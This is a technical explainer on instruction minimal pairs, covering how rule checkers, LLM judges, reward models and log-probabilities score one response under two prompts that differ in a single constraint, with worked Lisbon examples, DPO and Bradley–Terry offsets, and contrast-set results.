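# Instruction minimal pairs: testing and training whether language models register each constraint

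## What is an instruction minimal pair, and what makes one valid?

An instruction minimal pair is two prompts for a language model that are identical except for one requirement. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a system takes that requirement into account. They score the same response under each prompt. If the requirement is relevant to the response but the score doesn't change, the score must be based on something else. This works for both programs that grade answers and models that write them, and the difference between the two scores can also serve as a training signal.

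The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) gives the pair "The man drinks coffee everyday" and "The man drink coffee everyday", which differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) formalizes the idea by requiring the bad sentence to be exactly one error away from a good sentence with the same meaning. "A moons emerge" and "The moon emerges" therefore don't form a minimal pair, because they are several errors apart. In an instruction minimal pair, neither prompt is faulty, but a response can be right or wrong relative to the prompt it answers.

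### One pair, four cells

Let x1 be "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words" and x2 be "Describe Lisbon in over 100 words". Here is a response written for x1; call it y1:

> Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, spreads over steep hills above the Tagus estuary. Yellow trams climb its narrow streets past tiled façades, and the Belém Tower dates from the age of Portuguese sea voyages.

That is 35 words long. The response to x2, called y2, is a 120-word description that adds the earthquake of 1755, the food and the weather. Pairing each prompt with each response gives four cells.

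| | y1 (35 words) | y2 (120 words) |
|---|---|---|
| x1: "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words" | satisfies | violates |
| x2: "Describe Lisbon in over 100 words" | violates | satisfies |

Most evaluations compare two responses to the same prompt, which means comparing cells along a row. A scorer that simply gives longer answers higher marks gets the bottom row right and the top row wrong, but a test set with few short-answer prompts would hardly show the error. Comparing the two cells in the right-hand column does show it, because the scorer gives both the same mark. The response y2 is the same 120 words in both cells, so its length, style and accuracy cannot explain a difference in score. In *IOPO*, a method for training models on such pairs, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compare the table's diagonals, setting the two matching cells against the two mismatching ones.

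### Constraints and the things that score them

A constraint is one requirement in a prompt that a response can satisfy or violate. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts that programmers wrote into software, finds an average of 2.28 constraints per prompt and as many as 155 in the longest. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) divides constraints into hard constraints on form, such as length and keywords, and soft constraints on content and organisation, such as tone or the method of reasoning.

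A rule checker, which is code that reads a response and returns yes or no, can usually decide whether the response meets a hard constraint. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval out of 25 types of instruction that code can check, such as a ban on commas. Even these checks can go wrong. If the prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, an exact text match fails it. IFEval therefore reports a second, looser score, which repeats the check after removing the markup, the first line or the last line. But removing a line can also bring an overlong answer under its limit, so when a pair tests a word limit, the looser score can pass a response that breaks it.

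Tone and argument structure are harder to check with code, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate a response against an instruction or criterion. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests such judges on constraints like presenting the phenomenon, cause and solution in that order.

A reward model gives a prompt and response a single number, and developers train it on preference pairs: a prompt x with a preferred response yw and a dispreferred one yl. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

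P(yw preferred to yl, given x) = σ( r(x, yw) − r(x, yl) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r until the recorded preferences come out as likely as possible.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores *for the same prompt*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to r any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This is a problem for instruction pairs, because ordinary preference data constrain the differences between scores within a row of the Lisbon table but not within a column. A gap between r(x1, y2) and r(x2, y2) may therefore reflect the word limit or an arbitrary offset between the two prompts.

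Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO compares the model in training, π, with a fixed reference model, πref, usually the version from which training started. It treats

β log [ π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ]

as the reward: how much likelier the trained model makes a response than the reference does, scaled by a constant β. With that in place of r, the loss for one preference pair is

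−log σ( β log [π(yw | x) / πref(yw | x)] − β log [π(yl | x) / πref(yl | x)] ).

Each update in standard DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO also compares only responses to the same prompt, so it never tests how well a single response fits two different prompts.

### Kinds of edit, and what a correct scorer does

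Five kinds of edit change a constraint. A sixth, the paraphrase, changes only the wording and serves as the control. How each edit affects the set of acceptable responses determines what a correct scorer should do.

| Edit | One prompt | The other prompt | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Describe Lisbon in under 50 words | Describe Lisbon | first set inside the second |
| Add | Describe Lisbon in under 50 words | Describe Lisbon in under 50 words, without commas | second set inside the first |
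| Reverse | Describe Lisbon and mention its trams | Describe Lisbon without mentioning its trams | disjoint |
| Change a value | Describe Lisbon in 30 to 60 words | Describe Lisbon in 50 to 90 words | partly overlapping |
| Substitute | Describe Lisbon in under 50 words | Describe Lisbon without commas | partly overlapping |
| Paraphrase (control) | Describe Lisbon in under 50 words | Using fewer than 50 words, describe Lisbon | identical |

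The edit type alone does not determine the relation. A change of value can produce any of the three. For example, every response under 50 words is also under 100, but no response can be both under 50 and over 100. The opening Lisbon pair is not an exact reversal, because the opposite of "under 50 words" is "50 words or more". IFEval (Zhou et al.) contains both value changes and paraphrases. It asks for 450 to 500 words in one place and 350 to 400 in another, and separately varies the phrasing around the same numbers.

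For any fixed response, the question is which of the two sets it belongs to. If it belongs to only one, its score should be higher under the prompt that it satisfies. If it belongs to both, or to neither, the verdict should stay put. (Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, sort their training pairs by the same set relations.)

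If the two prompts' sets of acceptable responses are disjoint, every response that is right for one prompt is wrong for the other, so switching prompts should change the verdicts on y1 and y2 in opposite directions. If the sets partly overlap, some responses are right for both prompts. For "30 to 60 words" and "50 to 90 words", a 55-word description of Lisbon should pass under both prompts, a 40-word one only under the first, and an 80-word one only under the second. If one set lies inside the other, switching prompts can change verdicts in only one direction. Changing "under 50 words" to "under 100 words" makes a 70-word answer acceptable but can't make an acceptable answer unacceptable.

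Deletion is a case of the last kind, and it is easy to get wrong. Removing the limit from "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words" leaves "Describe Lisbon", and y1, at 35 words, is still a good answer. Three of the four cells are now acceptable. Only y2's verdict should change, because it broke the limit and now has no limit to break. If a compliant response's score fell after the deletion, that would be a scoring error, so a test should not look for such a drop as evidence of success.

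The training data for *IOPO* have this problem. Zhang and colleagues made their second prompts by asking a language model to add, delete or revise constraints, choosing among the three at random with equal odds. In every case, they asked for a change that would make the existing answer no longer comply. That answer had already received full marks on all its constraints. An answer that obeys five constraints also obeys any four of them, unless the deleted text was itself an exception or a permission, so deletion alone cannot produce the requested result. A model asked to do this presumably either fails or changes something else as well. A later step has a model check the finished pairs for rationality, which may catch some of the faulty pairs.

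Everything above concerns pass-or-fail verdicts. With graded scores, a somewhat lower mark for y1 under "Describe Lisbon" would not show that the scorer had misread anything, because someone who set no word limit might reasonably find 35 words on Lisbon too short.

To remove a constraint from an instruction, *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) deletes the text that expresses it and leaves the other words unchanged. This works when each constraint has its own phrase, but less well when one phrase expresses two, as in "a haiku about Lisbon".

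### What makes a pair invalid

*The rest of the prompt still implies the constraint.* If a prompt also asks for "one short sentence", deleting "in under 50 words" hardly changes which answers are acceptable. Some overlaps are less obvious. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) combines many constraints in one prompt and, to keep them compatible, allows at least ten words for each paragraph. Under that rule, a demand for three paragraphs implies a minimum of 30 words, so deleting a separate demand for at least 25 words should change no score.

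Leftover cues also undermine a minimal pair. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems and flipped a pivotal word in each, such as changing "max" to "min". They then ran the models' code on the tests for the *original* problem, so a pass meant that the model had solved the old problem. The median pass rate was 46% when the original function name stayed in place, which could leave a name referring to a maximum on a problem about a minimum, and 34% when the name was neutral. Some of the drop probably occurred because the problems became harder to recognise, since hiding the name also lowered pass rates after other kinds of edit. But if the original name stays in, an experimenter cannot tell whether a model overlooked the edit or followed the old name despite it.

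*The edit changes the task, or several constraints at once.* In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied constraints that a prompt implies without stating. Their standard example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where the car has to be there to be washed. Their first benchmark removed the constraint by changing the errand from having the car washed before a drive to collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, but this also changed the purpose, the occasion and the length. In an audit of 100 such rewrites, only 4 met the researchers' later standard for a minimal pair, which required a difference of at most two words in length and a character similarity of at least 0.80.

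The replacement benchmark, CORE-100, uses edits as small as "couch" to "lamp", but Li and colleagues also checked each pair. Five people judged each version, at least four had to agree on the right action, and the edit had to reverse that action. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 made it into the benchmark. The amount of work behind these 100 pairs suggests that pairs a language model has generated without such checks deserve some suspicion.

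A small change in wording can also change several requirements at once. Changing "haiku" to "sonnet" replaces one word but alters the number of lines, the metre and the length. The difference between two prompts should therefore be counted in requirements, much as linguists count errors rather than letters. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method for training on grading criteria, includes a useful check. Its instructions call for changing exactly one fact in a prompt and then recording whether each criterion stays the same, changes its target or weight, or starts or stops applying. If two unrelated criteria change, the edit was not minimal.

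An edit can make a prompt contradict itself. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for 5 paragraphs and also for fewer than 20 words. Hardly any response to such a prompt is acceptable, so a scorer that gives every response a low score looks the same as one that has understood nothing. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out illogical combinations, then checked every prompt by hand. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints when they assemble training prompts. For their benchmark, IFBench, people confirmed that each constraint suited its prompt.

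Some constraints conflict with the task without making it impossible. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, can be written but is bound to be poor, and a low score for it may reflect a trade-off between usefulness and obedience. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* derives its constraints from responses that have already solved the task, which ensures that at least one good answer to the prompt exists. This safeguard covers only the original prompt, so the edited version needs its own check.

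*The fixed response should get the same verdict under both prompts.* A 75-word description of Lisbon violates both "under 50 words" and "over 100 words", so an unchanged score doesn't show whether the model registered the length constraint. A 35-word description of Porto also fails both prompts, because it describes the wrong city. Linguistic minimal pairs can have the opposite problem, where both items pass. Annotators for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection of minimal pairs, had to reject any pair in which both sentences were grammatical. Responses near a boundary are also risky, since whether a text has 49 words or 51 can depend on how one counts hyphens and headings. The gap between 50 and 100 in the Lisbon pair helps because no sensible way of counting moves a 35-word or a 120-word answer to the wrong side.

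### Sensitivity and invariance

Constraint sensitivity is how far a score or behaviour changes, in the right direction, when one constraint changes. Its counterpart, invariance, means that the score or behaviour stays the same when nothing relevant changes. An invariance pair tests this with two prompts that the same responses should satisfy, such as a prompt and its paraphrase.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) built both ideas into CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test might change the place name in a tweet addressed to an airline and check that the predicted sentiment stays the same. A directional test might add "You are lame." to the end and check that the predicted sentiment does not become more positive. Google's commercial sentiment system failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases, and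 neither figure could have been predicted from the other. Contrast sets, which are small edits to existing test items that usually change the correct answer, mainly test sensitivity to changes that matter.

Either kind of test is easy to pass on its own. A scorer that returns the same number for every prompt passes all invariance pairs. A scorer whose scores change erratically with any change in wording will, by chance, move in the right direction on about half of the sensitivity pairs.

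The second danger is real for language models because their outputs depend on wording as well as meaning. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) derived an upper bound on how far the log-probability of a model's next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning, and found the bound high and hard to bring near zero. A high upper bound doesn't show that large differences actually occur, although theirs correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked a measure of models' internal activity and found that harmless rewrites changed it strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. A change in score after an edit is therefore weak evidence unless a paraphrase of about the same size has been shown to change the score less.

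A paraphrase is a poor control for an added constraint because it adds no text. Li and colleagues instead add an irrelevant clause of the same length and form as the relevant one. For example, they compare "the couch is far too heavy to carry" with "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". The irrelevant clauses barely changed the models' choices, so any effect of the relevant clauses came from their content.

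The study by Ismailov and Asanova shows why tests of invariance and tests of sensitivity both need careful design. They report that mid-2025 models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases after up to 90% of the prompt was deleted, while only 54% of answers reacted to a flipped word. Deleting most of a prompt removes requirements along with noise, so it is a doubtful test of invariance. The study also counted any program that failed the original tests as a reaction, including broken programs. Since the models left around 8 to 15% of the problems unsolved before any edit, the true rate of adaptation to the flipped word was probably below 54%.

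### Registering a constraint and being able to satisfy it

Suppose a model writes 58 words when asked for under 50, and 95 when asked for over 100. A rule checker fails both answers, but the limit clearly affected their length, since the second is much longer than the first. Another model always writes 40 words, whatever the prompt. It passes "under 50 words" every time, even though the limit has no effect on what it writes.

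Ordinary compliance scores don't separate a model's ability to meet a constraint from whether it follows the instruction. IFBench, on which leading models of mid-2025 scored below 50%, includes constraints such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. A model that fails this constraint may have ignored the ratio, or it may have tried to keep it and miscounted. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates ability from instruction following by fixing the question, answer options and output format and changing only the opening instruction, so any difference in behaviour must come from the instruction.

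Correct answers can be just as ambiguous. In the car-wash experiments, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models favoured walking. The car has to come along at any distance, so a model whose answer depended on that fact should always prefer driving. GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" to every phrasing of the original question, but its preference still shifted with distance, much as it did when the errand was fetching coffee. It only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to change its answer to "drive". In all these cases, "registering" a constraint means only that the answer or score changes when the constraint does, which leaves open what happens inside the model.

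The same distinction applies to judges and reward models. A judge may register the required 2:1 ratio but miscount the questions in a long response, and its scores will then look like those of a judge that never registered the ratio. A test of registering alone should therefore use responses that are easy to classify, such as answers of 35 and 120 words, and leave the 48-word and 52-word answers for a separate test of counting.

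## How can one response be scored under two instructions?

Researchers have four main ways to put a number on a response. They can run a rule checker on it, ask an LLM judge, score it with a reward model, or compute how likely a language model is to write it. All four can score the same response under two prompts, but a gap between the two scores means something different in each case. With a reward model, the raw gap may mean nothing at all. (Where no work is named, the calculations that follow are original derivations, and the scores in them are invented.)

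| Scorer | What the score is | What a higher score under x1 than under x2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 1 if the response obeys the constraint, 0 if it doesn't | The response obeys the constraint in x1 and breaks the one in x2 |
| LLM judge | A verdict, or a rating such as 0 to 10 | The judge rated the response a better fit for x1, unless the gap is sampling noise |
| Reward model | A number fitted to human preferences | A better fit for x1, or an arbitrary offset between the prompts |
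| Log-probability | The logarithm of the chance that a model writes exactly this response | The model is likelier to write this response when given x1, even if the response is acceptable under both |

### Rule checkers test the pair and the response

A rule checker gives y1, the 35-word description of Lisbon, a score of 1 for x1 ("under 50 words") and 0 for x2 ("over 100 words"). The different scores confirm that the pair works, but they don't show that any model registered the word limit, since the model that wrote y1 might write 35 words regardless of the prompt.

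Testing that model takes its answers to both prompts, and all four cells. The four-cell difference adds the two matching cells and subtracts the two mismatched ones:

D = s(x1, y1) + s(x2, y2) − s(x1, y2) − s(x2, y1).

The Lisbon pair gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. A model that writes the same text for both prompts always gets 0 because the terms cancel. But a model that writes more for x2 than for x1 and still misses both limits also gets 0, so a checker can fail to detect that a model registered a constraint it didn't meet.

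The best possible D also depends on the edit. It is 1 after a deletion, because three of the four cells are acceptable, and 0 for an invariance pair.

A checker is also uninformative when every response passes or every response fails. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) presents a method for testing how well scorers select good responses from a pool that spans many prompts. It uses six responses to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. All six passed the strict check on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so the checker could not distinguish between responses on about half of the prompts. This problem is especially likely with deletion pairs, because a response to the shorter prompt may satisfy the deleted constraint by accident.

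### LLM judges: thresholds and repeated sampling

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input when its answers are sampled at random. Suppose a judge passes a borderline response 70% of the time under either prompt. With one verdict per prompt, the two verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even though the edit has no effect, and half of those differences will be in the expected direction. Averaging ten verdicts per prompt reduces the standard error of the gap between the two pass rates to about 0.2, so even a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance.

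Sampling more ratings doesn't help when the scale is too coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each judge, but pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied 27% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 36% with Claude Haiku 5.5. With three open-weight judges rating from 1 to 5, the most probable rating was 5 for 55% to 77% of responses. A response that already gets a 5 under one prompt cannot score higher under the other. For the open-weight judges, the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which can show a change in the judge's confidence even when the most probable rating stays at 5.

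Thresholds also discard information. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their trained models by having GPT-4o rate each constraint from 0 to 10, and they counted a response as correct only if every constraint received a 10. A fall from 10 to 9 on one constraint can therefore change the verdict, but a fall from 9 to 2 cannot. This rule is reasonable for measuring full compliance but poor for measuring constraint sensitivity. For an instruction pair, the edited constraint's rating is more informative than the overall verdict.

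### A reward model's raw difference can mislead

A reward model's training loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the score leaves the loss unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. If the same response is scored under two prompts, x1 and x2, adding f changes the difference between the scores by f(x1) − f(x2). Pairwise training does not determine this amount.

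Here is an example in which a reward model gets both ordinary comparisons right:

| | y1 (35 words) | y2 (120 words) |
|---|---|---|
| x1: under 50 words | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| x2: over 100 words | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Under x1 the short response, y1, scores higher than the long one, y2, and under x2 the long one scores higher. Yet y1 scores 3.0 under x2, the prompt it violates, and only 2.0 under x1, the prompt it satisfies. Anyone who looked only at y1 would conclude that the model had applied the word limit backwards. Subtracting 2 from both scores in the bottom row doesn't change the training loss, but y1 then scores 2.0 under x1 and 1.0 under x2, while y2 scores 1.0 under x1 and 1.5 under x2. Each response then scores higher under the prompt it satisfies.

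Trained reward models seem to have sizeable offsets of this kind. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored fixed responses under prompts taken from unrelated items. The choice of wrong prompt changed the score about as much as the choice of response did, although there is little reason for a response that answers none of the prompts to score much better under one than another. They also found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same responses. This second result is weaker evidence for an offset, because much of the between-prompt variation remained when they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. Part of it must therefore come from similarities among responses originally written for the same prompt.

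Raw gaps still carry some information despite these offsets. For five of those reward models, a response scored higher under its own prompt than under any of four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases. The pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this, so the models must have generalised beyond what the loss requires. However, a random prompt is usually about a different subject. Changing only a word limit should affect the score much less, so an offset could more easily hide the effect.

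Offsets also make it risky to use the same cutoff score for different prompts. In the same study, for five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset kept 46% to 60% of those in its successor, HelpSteer2. Some of that change may come from differences between the responses in the two datasets. Still, a score of 2.0 may mark an acceptable answer to one prompt but not to its edited version.

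Other kinds of training data can determine the offset. If people give each response an absolute rating and the reward model learns to predict those ratings, adding f(x) makes the predictions worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without a term that fits each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the term selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. It was slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 75.3% accuracy against 76.1%, so accuracy within prompts is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable between prompts.

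Another option is to collect preferences across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If annotators compared y1 as an answer to x1 with y1 as an answer to x2, their choices would constrain the difference between y1's scores under the two prompts, which ordinary preference data leave open. But standard reward models learn to rank responses and not instructions, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*.

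### The four-cell difference removes the offset

Without such data, one can still use a combination of scores in which the offset disappears. Add f(x) to every score in the four-cell difference:

D′ = [r(x1, y1) + f(x1)] + [r(x2, y2) + f(x2)] − [r(x1, y2) + f(x1)] − [r(x2, y1) + f(x2)]

= r(x1, y1) + r(x2, y2) − r(x1, y2) − r(x2, y1) = D.

Each prompt occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so f(x1) and f(x2) both cancel. Each response also occurs once with each sign, so if a reward model adds the same bonus to every long answer whatever the prompt, that bonus cancels too. A length bias that varies with the prompt would remain.

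In the table above, D = 2.0 + 3.5 − 1.0 − 3.0 = 1.5, both before and after the subtraction from the bottom row. D is positive exactly when there is some constant c that, added to both scores under x2, makes each response score higher under its own prompt than under the other. Here, y1 requires 2.0 > 3.0 + c, so c must be below −1, and y2 requires 3.5 + c > 1.0, so c must be above −2.5. Any c between −2.5 and −1 works, and the width of that range is 1.5, which equals D.

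In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a real reward model. They scored each response under two prompts that differed only in one demographic word, such as "white" or "black". Responses written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 higher on average under that prompt than under the other. Responses written for the "black" prompt also scored higher under the "white" prompt, by 0.153, so the raw gap made them appear to fit the wrong prompt better.

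Demir and colleagues separated the two effects. The average of the two gaps, about 0.24, is a constant preference for the "white" prompt. Half the difference between them, about 0.09, is a bonus that each response receives under the prompt it was written for. The constant preference cancels in the four-cell difference, 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178, which leaves twice the bonus. This difference would ideally be zero where the demographic word should not affect the answer.

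These are averages over many responses, and single responses varied widely. The typical absolute gap was 0.508, and 69% of responses scored higher under the "white" prompt. One response per prompt would therefore give an unreliable estimate, even with a reward model that always gives the same response the same score. Sampling several responses to each prompt and averaging D over them gives a more reliable estimate.

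D can be positive even when the reward model scores the wrong response higher under one instruction. For example, if the scores were 5 and 1 in the first row and 3 and 2 in the second, D would be 3, but the wrong response would score higher under x2. Researchers should therefore report the two within-prompt comparisons alongside D.

The unit of D also depends on the scorer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model's D is the sum of two log-odds, one for preferring y1 under x1 and one for preferring y2 under x2. A judge's D is in rating points. So if a reward model and a judge both give a D of 1.5, we can't tell from that which is more sensitive.

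### DPO and the term that depends on the prompt

DPO has an offset of its own. It treats a scaled log-ratio as the reward, but Rafailov and colleagues show that a reward and the model that best satisfies it are related by

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π is the trained model, πref is the reference model, and

Z(x) = Σy πref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Z(x) sums over every response that the reference model could write to x, and it is larger when that model already tends to answer x well. Computing it is impractical. DPO doesn't need it, since β log Z(x) cancels within each training pair. For one response under two prompts, the reward gap is

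r(x1, y) − r(x2, y) = β log [π(y | x1) / πref(y | x1)] − β log [π(y | x2) / πref(y | x2)] + β log [Z(x1) / Z(x2)],

and the last term doesn't cancel.

That term can be large even when the prompts are nearly identical. Let β be 1, and let a response earn a reward of 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reference model obeys "under 50 words" in only 20% of its answers. Then Z(x1) = 0.2e + 0.8 ≈ 1.34. Without the limit, every answer complies, so Z(x2) = e ≈ 2.72. The 35-word response earns a reward of 1 under both prompts, but its log-ratio, the part researchers can compute, is 1 − ln 1.34 ≈ 0.70 with the limit and 1 − ln 2.72 ≈ 0 without it. The gap of 0.70 comes entirely from the rewards that the reference model's other answers earn.

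*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) compares responses to different prompts. It assumes that differences in Z(x) correlate with differences between the prompts, and it uses weights to reduce their effect. If "differences" means differences in wording, the example above shows how the assumption can fail. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that a method that trains on single responses has to learn Z(x) explicitly. Ordinary DPO won't supply Z(x), because its objective gives the model no incentive to keep a good estimate of it (*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, 2026).

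The four-cell difference avoids the problem because both Z terms cancel. Setting f(x) = β log Z(x) in the earlier proof shows this, and it is why Zhang and colleagues could leave the terms out of the full IOPO loss. They also tested a reduced version that compares one response under two prompts. The Z terms don't cancel there, but the formula still omits them, so it compares log-ratios instead of the rewards from which the method starts.

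When responses are scored with DPO's log-ratio, the four-cell difference is the trained model's four-cell difference in log-probability minus the reference model's, multiplied by β. If training has changed nothing, the result is zero, even if both models follow the constraint perfectly. The difference therefore measures how much sensitivity to the constraint the model has gained or lost since training began.

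### What a shift in log-probability means

A language model's log-probability for a response has no free offset, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1. But it measures how likely the model is to write the response, which can change even if the response remains equally acceptable.

Let x1 be "Describe Lisbon in under 50 words" and x2 be the same prompt with the limit deleted. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers to x2 happen to be under 50 words, and that all its answers to x1 are. If the limit acts purely as a filter, keeping the short answers in their original proportions, each of them must become ten times as likely:

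log π(y1 | x1) − log π(y1 | x2) = ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats,

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. So deleting the limit lowers the log-probability of y1 by 2.3, although y1 is a perfectly acceptable answer to both prompts. The score falls because longer answers now compete with it. If the limit also changes the proportions among the short answers, the average shift over answers written for x1 can only be larger than ln 10.

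The size of the shift depends on how often the model complies without the constraint. If 90% of unconstrained answers were under 50 words, the same calculation would give only ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.1. A small shift can mean that the model ignored the constraint, or that it would have complied anyway.

Comparing a compliant response with a non-compliant one shows more of the limit's effect than either does alone. Suppose that compliance rises from 10% without the limit to 80% with it, and that the relative probabilities of responses within each group stay the same. Each compliant response becomes eight times as likely, so its log-probability rises by about 2.1 nats. Each non-compliant response falls to two-ninths of its former probability, so its log-probability falls by about 1.5 nats. The four-cell difference is 2.1 + 1.5 = 3.6 nats, which is the change in the log-odds that the model complies.

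In real models the other proportions do change. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, which measures these shifts word by word, warns that a negative shift can mean either that the text violates the constraint or that the deletion changed the model's predictions in an unrelated way. This kind of scoring also needs the model's token probabilities, which services that return only text don't provide.

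### Length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), so small effects on each token add up. Suppose the wording of x1 makes every token 0.02 nats more likely than x2 does, for reasons unrelated to the word limit. This adds 0.9 nats over a 45-token response and 3.1 over a 155-token response. The four-cell difference then falls by 2.2, almost enough to cancel an effect of ln 10, or about 2.3.

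Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes this drift, since both responses then gain 0.02 per token. But it distorts effects that apply to the whole response. The 2.3 nats from the deletion example become 0.051 per token in a 45-token response and 0.015 in a 155-token one, so the same constraint appears to matter less in longer answers. Dividing DPO's log-ratio by length also stops the Z terms from cancelling, because Z(x1) is then divided by a different number for each response.

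Neither the total nor the per-token score is right for every pair, so researchers can report both when y1 and y2 differ greatly in length, as they must if the constraint is a word limit. They can also replace x2 with a paraphrase of x1 and score the same two responses again. The four-cell difference should then be close to zero, and any remainder estimates the effect of wording alone.

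## What have contrast sets and counterfactual data shown about shortcuts?

Researchers used minimal edits to test text classifiers before applying them to instructions. A classifier assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It can often get the right label from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data but isn't what the task is meant to test. In SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples but often occur in its contradictions. A model can use these words as evidence against entailment without understanding either sentence. An ordinary test set won't reveal this, because its examples come from the same source and have the same pattern.

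### Contrast sets

To expose such shortcuts, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed editing existing test items by hand. Each edit changes the correct answer but keeps most of the wording, including whatever a shortcut relies on. They define the local decision boundary around a test item x as the set of its labelled neighbours,

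{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε },

where y′ is the correct label for x′ and d is a distance between texts. A contrast set is a sample of these neighbours, usually ones whose label differs from that of x. In practice nobody computed d. Experts judged which texts were close enough.

The experts were language-processing researchers, usually the people who had built the dataset. They listed the phenomena the dataset should test, drew items from its test set, and edited them to match the list. They used no models in this process so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. An edit took one to three minutes for most of the ten datasets, but about 15 minutes for sentence parsing.

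Gardner and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, contrast consistency. A model gets credit for a contrast set only if it labels every item correctly, including the original. For a pair of texts with two possible labels, the model must get both rows of the four-cell table right, which is a stronger requirement than a positive four-cell difference.

Humans took the same test on four of the datasets. They were the researchers themselves, working on items that others had edited.

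| Dataset and task | Model, original → edited items | Model's contrast consistency | Humans, original → edited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 → 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 → 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref: whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 → 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES: apply a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 → 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

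The human scores make it unlikely that the edited items were simply harder, except perhaps in Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. The model's score fell most on DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic over a passage, from 79.9 to 54.2.

The parsing result shows why it helps to measure consistency as well as accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original attachments and 46.0% on the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got about 30% of pairs right (0.647 × 0.460). It therefore tended to fail on one version when it succeeded on the other, as one would expect from a parser with a fixed preference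 for each word sequence. On IMDb, the same calculation predicts 79% of pairs right, close to the actual 77.8%, so there is no sign of such a preference there. Anyone who scores instruction pairs can make this comparison without collecting more data.

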